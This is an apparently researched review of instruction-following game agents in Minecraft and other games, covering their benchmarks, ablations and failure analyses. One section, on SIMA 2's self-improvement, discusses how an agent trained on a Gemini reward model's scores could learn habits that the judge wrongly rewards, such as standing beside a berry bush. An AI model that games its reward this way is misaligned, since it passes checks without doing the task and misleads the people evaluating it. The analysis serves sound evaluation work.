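The same policy collected nearly 18 times as much sand when it received a sound instead of a sentence, so it had the skill. Lenzen and colleagues suggest that text does worse because people in MineCLIP's training videos often say things unrelated to the game, such as "please like this video", whereas a digging sound nearly always accompanies digging.

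The clip produced less than a third as much wood as the sentence, so a diagnosis based only on the clip would have underestimated the agent. Text can also do better than it did here, because Lenzen and colleagues spent little effort on wording, and STEVE-1 collects far more dirt with a longer prompt. Sound generally did much worse than text or clips at placing blocks, since placing dirt sounds very similar to digging it.

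Another way to isolate translation is to freeze the policy and train only the part that supplies its goals. Cai and colleagues did this with GROOT, replacing its video encoder with a text encoder. After training, the agent collected an average of 3.7 pieces of wood in 30 seconds, up from 0.4, and 11.5 pieces of stone, up from 1.8. Seagrass collection didn't improve, perhaps because only about 300 recordings showed it. Because the policy was frozen, the gains came entirely from better goals. Cai and colleagues still consider GROOT's control through text weak.

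### Showing the whole process

GROOT avoids much of the translation problem by using longer videos as instructions, which can show how to do something as well as the result. Its videos last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, compared with less than a second for STEVE-1's clips.

In training, an encoder turns a recording into a goal vector g, and the policy learns to reproduce the player's actions in that recording. The encoder could fill g with details that are useless anywhere else, such as the position of a particular tree. Training therefore also penalises g for information that a second encoder couldn't have inferred from the earlier frames. In simplified form, it minimises

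−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g) + 0.01 × KL(q(g | whole recording) ‖ p(g | frames so far))

where q and p are the two encoders' probability distributions over goals, and KL measures how far the first is from the second. With this penalty, GROOT collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it.

Too strong a penalty could leave g with no information. *GROOT-2* (2024), which describes the next version of the agent, calls this danger "posterior collapse". Every goal becomes the same point and no longer influences the policy, so the agent would behave the same way whatever video it received. GROOT-2 also adds a relatively small set of labelled examples to bring its goals closer to what people mean.

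In Cai and colleagues' tests, people preferred GROOT's attempts to those of STEVE-1 when it was given clips about 70% of the time. GROOT did especially well when the method mattered, as in digging down three blocks and then covering the hole. But it also differed from STEVE-1 in its training data and network design, so the comparison doesn't show how much the longer videos contributed.

Some of GROOT's remaining failures had little to do with the instruction. It built a snow golem in 60% of attempts and made obsidian in 50%, and it often failed because it couldn't tell which item was in which slot. It is also sensitive to the choice of video. When Cai and colleagues joined a video of chopping trees to one of hunting animals, GROOT did both, but each at about 60% of the level it reached with a single video.

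### Imagining the next step

When a user gives a written instruction rather than a video, *MineDreamer* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2024) generates a picture to use instead. Its agent uses an image generator and a language model that can process images to draw what the player might see a little later, given the instruction and the current view. Another network turns this picture into a goal for STEVE-1's policy, and the cycle repeats as the view changes.

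STEVE-1's translation network never receives the current view. MineDreamer uses the same policy but gives it goals that fit the scene, and it collected 1.4 times as much wood, 2.1 times as much dirt and 1.7 times as many seeds as STEVE-1 did with text. Because the policy is the same, these gains are good evidence that STEVE-1's goals limited its performance.

Zhou and colleagues then changed the pictures and measured how much the agent collected:

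| Picture used as the goal | Wood | Dirt |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures throughout | 24.3 | 65.2 |
| One picture, made at the start | 18.7 | 53.5 |
| Pictures from a simpler generator | 22.9 | 59.5 |
| Random noise | 2.7 | 10.9 |

The noise result shows that the content of the picture matters. It is less certain that updating the picture helps, because the confidence intervals for a single picture and for updated pictures overlap. Dividing MineDreamer's totals by its advantage over STEVE-1 suggests that STEVE-1 collected about 17 pieces of wood and 31 blocks of dirt. If so, a single picture that fits the starting view accounts for most of the gain in dirt but very little of the gain in wood. This would make sense if the agent can dig in one place but has to keep finding new trees.

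The timing of the training pictures matters too. If they always show the completed task, the generator may paint a broken block of dirt into the sky when the agent is looking up. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by also using moments before completion, and moments after it so that the agent would learn to continue. When they used only the moments before completion, dirt collection fell from 65.2 to 30.3.

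They also tried retrieving real clips that matched the instruction and the current view. By their ratios, this did slightly worse than STEVE-1's text prompts on wood, seeds and distance, apparently because the retrieved scenes still differed from the agent's surroundings. GROOT works with videos from a different landscape, so this sensitivity to mismatched scenes may be specific to STEVE-1's policy and its very short goals.

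The GROOT and MineDreamer teams each tested whether an agent could dig down to the level where diamonds occur and then tunnel horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16%) and MineDreamer in 5 of 50 (10%), while STEVE-1 found none in either test. These counts are small, but the way STEVE-1 failed is informative. It kept its height for a while, then sank to the unbreakable rock at the bottom of the world. Cai and colleagues think this happened because STEVE-1's goals can't represent horizontal mining. But MineDreamer uses the same kind of goal and the same policy, and it could stay level for much longer, so the lack of updates to STEVE-1's goal may have mattered more.

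MineDreamer's main cost is time. A good picture can take seconds to generate, while Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second.

### Attention and memory in VPT

Ablations can show that part of a model matters without showing what it does. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of the version of VPT tuned to obtain diamonds, which they chose partly because its weights are public. This model takes no instructions, but STEVE-1 inherits its design, and its internals show how default behaviour works.

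VPT's memory holds 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, but making a diamond pickaxe can take it three to ten minutes. Jucys and colleagues recorded the weights that its 64 attention heads use to combine information from the remembered frames. The heads gave most weight to the last three or four frames and to a few older ones, such as those where a block broke or a message announced a new tool. The researchers speculate that these older frames help VPT track its progress. Attention weights show which frames the network could be using, but its action may depend on something else.

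When its memory was reset at every step, VPT barely managed to reach a tree and chop one log, and it never crafted anything. This shows that memory matters even when one frame seems enough to choose the next action, although the constant resets also put the network in an unfamiliar condition.

Another test replaced 128 frames with solid red, which effectively erased VPT's memory once. VPT was facing a tree, and its probability of attacking rose back to nearly 100% within a few frames of the picture returning. Its camera predictions, which were less certain, took much longer to recover.

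The most detailed experiment used a 15-second recording of 300 frames. For each frame, the researchers set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the action probabilities changed. Because the frames were fixed, any change came from the zeroed output. Zeroing a single output had a meaningful effect only when VPT was uncertain whether to attack.

Jucys and colleagues argue that this isn't merely a result of how networks convert scores to probabilities, because log-probabilities showed nearly the same pattern. But log-probabilities also barely change when the probability is near 100%, and the researchers did see some effect near 0%, where log-probabilities can change. Log-odds would be a better test because they don't flatten at either end.

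The conversion also helps explain why default behaviour can override an instruction. VPT often attacks a nearby tree with a probability above 99.99%, which is a lead of about 9.2 points over all other actions in the network's raw scores. An instruction that cuts this lead by one point lowers the probability only to 99.97%. With λ at 6.5, guidance would increase the cut to 7.5 points and lower the probability to about 85%.

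### The villager under the leaves

Because vision networks often rely on misleading cues, Jucys and colleagues placed a villager in brown clothes where a tree's trunk should be, under its leaves and upper logs, and used invisible barriers to keep the villager still. VPT usually went for this "villager-tree" and killed the villager in about 30% of episodes, which took around 20 punches. When villagers under leaves could move, VPT sometimes attacked them, but they soon ran away and VPT stopped attacking.

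The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation because VPT competently pursues something that resembles a tree. Images of the network's internal responses didn't clearly separate the villager from the tree, and from a distance VPT seemed to respond more to foliage than to trunks. These observations are consistent with VPT mistaking the villager for a trunk. Changing the clothes and the leaves separately would show which triggers the attack.

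One result suggests that VPT did distinguish the villager from a tree to some extent. When the researchers blocked every attack with a probability below 99%, the agent left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe. However, it then got stuck trying to dig through grass, because the rule also blocked many lower-probability attacks that it needed.

Other trials show that a single episode can be misleading. Given an iron pickaxe and a choice between a tree and diamond ore, VPT chose the tree the first time and the ore the second. In another episode, it received enough logs to make a crafting table, dropped them and went to find trees. That did not happen again for more than 500 episodes.

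Jucys and colleagues also briefly tested STEVE-1. Given the instruction "chop trees", it ran to a village house and spent several minutes destroying it. Village houses often contain logs, so the agent may have been collecting wood from the nearest source, or it may attack blocks by default, whatever the instruction. Repeating the test with "go swimming" would help separate these explanations.

### Changing behaviour from the inside

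If researchers know which internal activity represents a behaviour, they should be able to control the behaviour by changing that activity. Jucys and colleagues recorded the activity in an early layer of VPT as it processed a picture of a tree, then subtracted the activity for an empty field. VPT kept punching the air when they added three times this difference to the same layer during play, and didn't punch a tree directly in front of it when they subtracted the difference instead.

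This is causal evidence that the layer affects attacking, but the method controlled behaviour poorly, because the agent that punched the air could no longer complete its usual tasks. The researchers found the multiplier by trial and error. Guidance also amplifies a difference between two sets of numbers, but it recalculates that difference for every frame, which may be why it disrupts behaviour less. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports more generally that the effect of such a change depends on the layer, the strength of the change and the model, and that the change may disrupt other behaviour.

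Research on smaller games is more precise. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and identifies internal channels that represent the boxes' planned routes. On a large 40-by-40 level, these plans faded before they were complete. Adjusting the network's weights made the plans extend further, and the network solved the level. A successful repair like this is stronger evidence about a mechanism than a change that makes an agent punch at empty space.

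*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that there has been relatively little interpretability research in robotics. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot policies that take instructions and identifies some internal features that are more active in certain failed runs and others that are more active in successful ones. These associations suggest where to intervene, but a feature may be active because the run is already failing.

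*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (2026) studies language models that learned a board game by reinforcement learning. It finds that training changed which information dominated the models' internal activity more than which information was present. STEVE-1's response to guidance suggests something similar, since the goal was already affecting the network but had too little weight. To look for causes, the study pairs boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves, then copies internal activity from one board's run into the other's. This design could be used to study instructions more directly.

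Researchers could do the same with STEVE-1 by showing it identical frames with the goals "get dirt" and "chop a tree". Copying the activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, would show at which layers the goal still changes the action and at which the scene determines it instead.

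## Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar games

Most of the experiments so far used a handful of instructions in a single game. Google DeepMind tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 on much larger sets of tasks in many games, including some the agents had never trained on. The success rates still combine how skilled the agents are with how well instructions control them.

### SIMA 1 in seven environments

Abi Raad and colleagues scored SIMA 1 on 1,485 tasks across seven environments, three built for research and four commercial games. The agent did best in Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects, and in WorldLab, which has simple mechanics such as sensors and doors. It did worse in the commercial games and in Construction Lab, where agents build structures from blocks. It completed 40% of tasks in Goat Simulator 3, according to *One Agent, Many Environments*, a summary of the research. On a separate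 set of No Man's Sky tasks that people also attempted, it completed 34%.

Combat, tool use and building tended to be harder than other skills because they require precise actions or a good sense of space. But tasks within a category can differ a lot. The "look" category, for instance, includes both looking up and steering a spaceship until a planet comes into view.

These averages are a poor measure of reliability. Three separately trained copies of SIMA 1 each attempted every task in the commercial games once. If one of the three attempts at a task succeeded, every copy might manage it a third of the time, or one copy might have mastered it while the other two can't do it at all.

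### Practice in other games

To test transfer, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a separate version of SIMA 1 for each environment, leaving that environment out of its training, and then tested it there. They also trained specialists, each on a single environment. Google DeepMind (2024) summarises the results relative to the specialists, whose score counts as 100:

| Agent | Trained to act in the test game? | Received instructions? | Average score |
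|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Yes, and in other games | Yes | About 165 |
| Specialist | Yes, and in no other game | Yes | 100 |
| Version with the test game left out | No | Yes | About 90 |
| Version without language | Yes, and in other games | No | Just above 30 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to control. On these tasks, an agent with instructions but no practice in the game scored about three times as high as one with practice but no instructions, so knowing what the user wanted helped more than having played the game before.

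This was partly because many tasks don't depend on the game. "Go down the hill" means the same thing in every game, colours keep their names, and the left mouse button usually grabs or uses an object. The agents without practice did well on such tasks and poorly on actions specific to one game, while the specialists showed the opposite pattern. A score of 90 therefore doesn't mean that an agent had 90% of a specialist's skills in a new game.

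The specialists were also weak baselines in some games because they had little data. Some of the unfamiliar games weren't completely new, since SIMA 1's pretrained vision networks had processed footage of them. Goat Simulator 3 is the exception, because the vision networks had no footage of it. The version that had never trained on that game still did about as well as the specialist.

### SIMA 2 and experienced players

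SIMA 2 trained in ten environments. It succeeded 65% of the time on tasks from these environments, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). SIMA 2 thus closed 85% of the gap between SIMA 1 and human players.

SIMA 1's 31% comes from the newer, stricter tests, so it can't be compared with the 40% in Goat Simulator 3. Google DeepMind tested both agents on the new tasks, which makes the comparison between them much fairer, though it may still favour SIMA 2. The original SIMA 1 was never trained to act in Hydroneer or Wobbly Life, and Google DeepMind added Space Engineers only for SIMA 2. If the company didn't retrain SIMA 1, three of the ten environments were new to it. This wouldn't explain the whole difference, because SIMA 2 also did better in nearly all the others.

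SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on both human-judged and program-scored tasks, so the gain is less likely to have come from a quirk of one scoring method.

The human players had experience with each game from helping to record the training data, but they often ran out of time because some tasks allowed as little as three seconds. They lost time when they weren't paying attention at the start, when the connection lagged, or when the controls required quick, precise movements. Google DeepMind therefore scored them both with and without the agents' time limits, and treats the score without limits as a rough ceiling. SiliconANGLE doesn't say whether the 71% human baseline is the score with or without limits.

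For sequences of tasks, SIMA 2 received each new instruction after completing the previous one, whereas the players got the whole list at the start and had to work through it in order. The players could plan ahead, but they also had to keep track of their place in the list.

Google DeepMind reported a no-language ablation for SIMA 1 but not for SIMA 2. The stricter rules make it harder for an agent to pass by habit, and SIMA 2 clearly responds to unusual requests. But nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 65% an agent with the same skills would have achieved without instructions.

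### Why fighting and gathering lag behind

SIMA 2 came close to human players at interacting with things (talking to a character or using a workbench) and at managing objects (picking something up or buying a chair). It lagged further behind in combat and resource gathering.

Google DeepMind attributes the trouble with combat partly to the physical difficulty of the controls. To kill a deer in Valheim, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer runs, the player has to chase it, which takes split-second decisions and some luck. A model can interpret "hunt a deer" correctly and still miss. People did substantially better at combat when they had no time limit, so SIMA 2 may have failed some tasks because it was too slow. Google DeepMind lifted the limit only for people, so it is unclear how much the agent would have improved without it.

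The company gives no specific reason for the gap in resource gathering. One likely cause is that the resource may be out of sight. To mine limestone, an agent has to find some, equip a tool and keep it aimed until the rock breaks, whereas using a workbench may take one key press once the agent is next to it. SIMA 2 also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its responses, and an agent that forgets where it has looked will search badly.

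These explanations concern skill. If they are right, a clearer instruction should help less in combat than in gathering, where a user could tell the model where the limestone is. Google DeepMind didn't test this.

### ASKA and Minecraft

Google DeepMind measured SIMA 2's success in two held-out environments, ASKA and the MineDojo version of Minecraft. These are games in which the agent was never trained to act, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

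In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village and gives its inhabitants jobs. The game was released unfinished in June 2024, so Gemini is unlikely to have learned much about it from the internet. Minecraft is a different test because Gemini was surely trained on an enormous amount of writing about it, which SIMA 2 must connect to blocky graphics and unfamiliar controls.

SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up something right beside it. It failed when told to find a campfire, although it had encountered campfires in other games. SIMA 2 wrote that it would look around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked over and reported that it had found one. It also worked out unfamiliar menus by reading the text on the buttons.

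However, ASKA resembles Valheim, which SIMA 2 had trained on. Both are survival games with a Norse setting, in which players gather wood, build shelters and fight monsters. Success in ASKA shows that the agent can cope with new graphics, menus and rules, but the activities were mostly familiar.

In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 types of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 succeeded in at least some attempts at 26 of them, including mining coal and fighting zombies and skeletons.

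The 52% is the share of task types in which SIMA 2 succeeded at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Each type of task had 15 starting configurations, or 750 in all, so an agent that succeeded exactly once in each of 26 types would have an overall success rate of 26/750, or 3.5%. SIMA 2 did better than that, given its lead over SIMA 1, but a count of task types doesn't distinguish occasional success from reliable success. It can also miss skills, because an agent with a 10% chance of success at a task has a 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, chance of failing all 15 attempts.

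### What can 16 tasks show about people?

Experienced players are a poor comparison for an agent in a new game, so Google DeepMind recruited people who played video games but had never played either game. It gave them written explanations of the rules and controls, and counted only their first attempts because people learn a game's basics within two or three tasks. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

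These percentages match 3 successes out of 16 and 8 out of 25. If each task had one attempt, the uncertainty is large. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Game | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineDojo | 3 of 16 | 19% | 7% to 43% |
| ASKA | 8 of 25 | 32% | 17% to 52% |

One more success in MineDojo would have raised the rate from 19% to 25%. Several attempts per task would narrow the intervals, but the choice of 16 tasks out of 50 would remain a source of error.

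Google DeepMind suggests that SIMA 2's first performance in a new game is approaching a human newcomer's, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, and agents because they explored badly, so doubling the time limit might raise the human score considerably and barely change the agent's. People would also improve during the session, whereas SIMA 2's network stays fixed while it plays and its short memory holds little of what it has just learned.

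### The Gunk and generated worlds

Two further tests have no success rate. One used The Gunk, a dark, story-driven game in which the player cleans a planet with a suction device. None of SIMA 2's training games had such a device. A person gave SIMA 2 a series of instructions, and it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, where the researchers stopped. It scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas. When the words "absorb" and "hold" appeared on the screen, it inferred that it should hold down the left mouse button.

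This is good evidence that SIMA 2 can learn a new action from text on the screen. It is weaker evidence that SIMA 2 can finish a game, because the person decided what to do next and could choose instructions that suited the agent.

Google DeepMind also placed SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, another of its models, generated from text or images. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research environments, but it could walk to landmarks that a user named. Nearly all the tasks in these worlds involved navigation, the skill that had transferred most easily for SIMA 1.

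### Gemini without action training

Google DeepMind also tested ordinary Gemini models on the program-scored tasks from the ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on prompts to make them format their actions correctly.

SIMA 2 started as a Flash-Lite model, so nearly all of its success depends on what it learned from gameplay. Flash-Lite could presumably explain how to chop down a tree, but it couldn't move the mouse by the right amount, detect when it had moved too far, and correct the error before the situation changed. Google DeepMind concludes that pretraining on text and images doesn't produce this ability and that developers have to train it separately.

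That conclusion dates from 2025 and combines several problems. One is that the games keep running while the model thinks. Luo and colleagues report an experiment that isolates the effect of this delay. The developers of Gamer, a smaller model trained on thousands of hours of play, compared one version of it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on four benchmarks. The paused-game scores below are the running-game scores plus the reported losses.

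| Model | Game pauses while the model thinks | Game keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer (8 billion parameters) | 33.9 | 29.5 |

The larger model scored much higher than the smaller one when the game paused for it to choose an action, but much lower when the game kept running. Its understanding and choice of actions were the same in both conditions, so it lost about two-thirds of its score solely because it was too slow.

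RealtimeBench, another test in Luo and colleagues' review, describes each game in text, so the model doesn't have to interpret images. GPT-6.1 Sol takes about 19 seconds to respond. It beat a faster model in five of six types of game when the games were paused while the models responded, but when the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and the faster model averaged 13.5.

Speed may therefore explain some of the gap between Gemini and SIMA 2, especially for the slower Gemini Pro, but it doesn't explain all of it. *Apprentice* reports that an agent built by prompting Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and more recent model than Flash-Lite, succeeded in only 16.0% of its attempts at playing games by keyboard and mouse. The researchers used scripted programs for their training data instead.

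*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) tests the opposite possibility, that skill with ordinary software carries over to tasks in physical spaces. It gives Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash purpose-built programs to operate with a keyboard and mouse. The model can send up to 16 inputs at once, and each operation finishes before the next begins. This removes most of the time pressure, so a good result would be weak evidence that the same model could hunt a deer in Valheim.

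Learning to act also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. The finished agent scored 8% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science questions. Google DeepMind describes these losses as minor. They are much smaller than those of earlier action-trained models, some of which could no longer hold a conversation, but the drop in science is noticeable. The losses probably don't matter for most game instructions, but they could matter for those that require the agent to work something out first.

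### Learning a new game from its own attempts

SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without further human demonstrations. Google DeepMind used three models for this, all based on Gemini:

1. A task setter looks at the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A reward model watches the recording and scores it from 0 to 100. It considers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
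4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats with the new version.

The first experiment in ASKA used a fixed list of tasks instead of the task setter. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours.

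In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks, focusing on those the agent scored badly on. One weakness was ASKA's crafting menu, which works differently from those in the training games, but SIMA 2 eventually learned to use it. A person then guided the improved agent through the early stages of the game, and it built a shelter within an hour. The original SIMA 2 didn't get nearly as far.

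Google DeepMind repeated the process in Genie 3's worlds. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it hadn't practised.

### Could a shared error pass unnoticed?

Training on a judge's scores is more worrying than usual here because Gemini models set, attempt and score the tasks, and may all misinterpret something in the same way.

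Errors in the reward model can matter a lot at the start, when the agent often fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that SIMA 2 succeeds in 20 attempts out of 100, and the reward model accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. It will accept 18 successes and 16 failures, so nearly half of the accepted attempts are failures. If the agent still improves to 60 successes out of 100, the reward model will accept 54 successes and 8 failures, and the share of failures among accepted attempts will fall to 13%.

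So scattered mistakes need not stop the process, because their share shrinks as the agent gets better. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the judge always approves when the agent stands beside a berry bush, training will favour standing there. The task setter could make this worse, because it directs practice towards skills with low scores, and berry picking would appear to need no more work.

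Using a small dataset, Google DeepMind adjusted the reward model's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with human choices between pairs of recordings. This checks whether better attempts get higher scores, but not whether 50 is the right threshold between failure and success.

The shelter is the best evidence against the worry that the agent learned only to score well with the reward model. The model's scores did not determine whether a shelter stood in the game at the end of the hour, and an agent that had learned only to raise those scores would not have built one, so at least some of the new skills must be real.

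The results on the fixed tasks are less secure because the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the final scores. The scores would not reveal an error that affected both. They would not reveal it in the natural Genie scenes either, since the reward model may wrongly reward the same habit in a forest as in a city. SIMA 2's average was higher than that of experienced players, but this doesn't show that it plays better than they do, because it had trained to satisfy this scoring scheme, which penalises unnecessary actions, and the players hadn't.

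Google DeepMind could have checked the ASKA results independently by scoring the agent before and after self-improvement with programs it already had. These programs score some ASKA tasks from the text on the screen, and it had used them to compare SIMA 1 and SIMA 2. For self-improvement, however, it reports only the reward model's scores. Genie's worlds have no such programs, so an independent check there would require people to watch the recordings.

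Newer work tries to avoid visual judges. In the generated games of *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, programs check each task against the game's internal state, so standing beside a bush doesn't count as picking berries unless the program is badly written. But a coding agent writes both the game and the check, so it could build the same misunderstanding of the task into both.

### Other agents, and which scores can be compared

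ByteDance published papers on two instruction-following agents in the weeks before Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2. *Lumine* reports a success rate above 80% in Genshin Impact on short instructions that take from ten seconds to several minutes to carry out. Some of the tasks had objectives or settings that weren't in the training data, but the game was familiar. *Game-TARS* reports twice the previous best success rate in Minecraft, which could still be low if the previous best was low. It also reports close to human performance in web games that the agent hadn't trained on.

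Luo and colleagues collect results for newer systems from 2026:

| Agent | Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player-1 | MineDojo-300 | 38.3% success | 12.6% for the best other agent |
| HiSTEVE | Four groups of Minecraft tasks | 85.0% success | 65.0% for OpenHA |
| TaskFrame | Killing creatures in Minecraft | 51% success | 31% for JARVIS-VLA |
| Gamer | Two new quests in Honkai: Star Rail | 80.0% and 83.6% of milestones | 34.4% and 47.9% earlier in its training |
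| Model trained with Game2Player | GameWorld | 53.1% progress | 30.0% before that training |

The numbers in each row come from the same test, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows. The last row, for example, uses *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark that gives credit for partial progress, so an agent could score 53% without finishing any task.

Even within a row, the results may compare whole systems rather than policies alone. HiSTEVE uses GPT-4o to choose each subtask and a separate detector to flag when a subtask may be finished. Its 20-point lead over OpenHA therefore doesn't show that HiSTEVE's policy follows a given instruction any better.

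Player-1's and SIMA 2's results on MineDojo tasks are hard to compare. SIMA 2 attempted 50 types of task and Player-1 a set of 300, so the mix of easy and hard tasks may be quite different. *Lumine*'s 80% and SIMA 2's 65% are equally hard to compare, because the games, tasks, time limits and rules for success all differ. The most useful missing experiment would be to run several of these agents on the same tasks, with the same time limits, in a game that none of them had trained on.

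The tests also differed in what was new to the model. Gamer was tested on new quests in a game for which it had about 1,000 hours of annotated play, so the game's menus, controls and characters were familiar. SIMA 2 had none of these advantages in ASKA. Both results count as generalisation, but Gamer's gives little evidence of how it would do in a different game.

One study in Luo and colleagues' review tested this directly by training models in 120 configurations, which varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the model size. More data improved performance in the training worlds, while a greater variety of worlds improved it in related worlds but only slightly in distant ones. Early in training, the models improved almost everywhere, apparently because they were learning to use the controls. Later improvements were limited to the training worlds and similar ones. This fits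 the results for SIMA 1, whose general skills carried over to new games while its game-specific skills did not.

Another study shows how a time limit can hide such differences. A small model learned from scripted players in two or three browser games and then played two games it hadn't trained on. On the first task in each, it succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the other methods. On the second task, every method scored 0 out of 30, because reaching the target took more than the 100 steps allowed. The methods did differ in partial progress on that task. In one game the model did slightly worse than the best alternative (58.0% against 59.6%), and in the other it did much better (39.4% against 24.3%).

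## What goes wrong: evidence from examined failures

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. To find the causes, researchers watch recordings of failed attempts.

Two benchmarks from spring 2026 include this kind of analysis. Both mostly test general-purpose vision-language models such as Claude and GPT. Agents trained on recorded play, such as STEVE-1 and SIMA 2, may therefore fail for a different mix of reasons.

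### Getting lost in MineExplorer

*MineExplorer* started with MCU's 3,382 atomic tasks and kept the 1,497 that a newcomer to Minecraft could work out from common sense, such as hunting a sheep but not brewing a healing potion. Claude Opus 4.6 then built scenes that each required one to four of these tasks in sequence. People rejected about a fifth of the scenes, which left 813.

The instruction doesn't list every step. An instruction to get a block of ore, for example, may leave out that the player must first prepare a tool. A program checks a milestone for each step, such as whether an item is in the inventory. Each of the 18 models had three minutes of game time per task and could see its last 20 frames. The table shows the success rates of five of the models.

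| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 2.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 22.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 8.1% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a longer chain offers more chances to fail. Opus 4.6 reached 57% of the milestones in two-step tasks, 55% in three-step tasks and 53% in four-step tasks, so its performance on each step barely changed. If the steps were independent, those rates would produce success rates of 32%, 17% and 8%, close to the actual ones. The share of milestones reached fell more between one-step and two-step tasks, from 78% to 57%. This fits the researchers' view that models struggle to infer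 what an instruction leaves out.

The researchers also score three abilities separately, and Opus 4.6 got 62% for perception, 55% for reasoning and 60% for action. A model that reaches a milestone earns credit for every ability the milestone requires, so these scores are not independent. A low reasoning score means only that the model reached fewer of the milestones that require reasoning.

Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.2 each completed three full runs, with similar success rates from run to run at each level of difficulty. This makes comparisons between models safer. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because an agent could complete different tasks in each run and still get the same success rate.

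People sorted the milestones that Opus 4.6 missed into six types of failure. Navigation failures were the most common, trouble gathering resources made up a noticeable share, and misidentified goals and badly executed actions each accounted for about a tenth. So Opus 4.6 seems to have failed to get where it needed to go much more often than it chose the wrong goal.

Forgetting can also make an agent lose its way, although the researchers treat navigation failures as failures of perception. When they cut Opus 4.6's memory from 20 frames to one, its success rate fell from 41% to 23%. Increasing the memory from 20 frames to 50 also lowered the success rate, to 38%, perhaps because old frames distracted the model from the current view.

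### Four kinds of failure in GameWorld

*GameWorld* covers 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including Tetris, Pac-Man and a Minecraft clone. The game pauses while the model thinks, and the model has 100 actions to complete each task. Some models press keys and move the mouse, some choose from named actions such as "jump", and some do both in separate tests, which gives 18 combinations of model and controls.

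Gemini 3 Flash with named actions made the most progress of any combination, completing 21.2% of the tasks and getting 41.9% of the way to the target on average. With the same limit on actions, a person new to the games completed 55.3% of the tasks, and one who had practised completed 77.1%. The gap between people and models is clear, but its size is uncertain because each human figure comes from a single postgraduate student.

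In ten full reruns of two Qwen models, success rates varied by chance, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points. Gemini's 0.6-point lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore too small to mean much.

The researchers describe four categories of failure:

- Instruction following: the model uses forbidden controls, ignores part of the request, or drifts away from the goal during a long attempt.
- Perception: it misreads the screen, for example by misjudging where an obstacle is.
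- Fine-grained action: it has the right idea but gets the timing or movement wrong. In Flappy Bird, two frames can look almost identical when one calls for a flap and the other for waiting.
- Long-horizon memory: it forgets its plan, or keeps repeating an action that has no effect.

They don't count the failures in each category, but other results narrow the possibilities. On average, only 0.8% of the models' actions were invalid, and nine of the 18 combinations produced essentially none. The main exception was GLM-4.6V, with 8.3%. Breaking the interface's rules therefore can't explain most of the failures. Ignoring the user's request might explain more of them, but the invalid-action rate doesn't measure that.

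Giving a model more history did not reliably fix forgetting. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL-235B a record of its last two rounds of play, its average progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keyboard and mouse. The increase is small enough to be due to chance.

One attempt in the Minecraft clone fits none of the four categories well. The agent kept mining the right resource but ran out of actions at 90% of the target. It understood the request and had the skill, but worked too slowly.

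### Six points at which an attempt can fail

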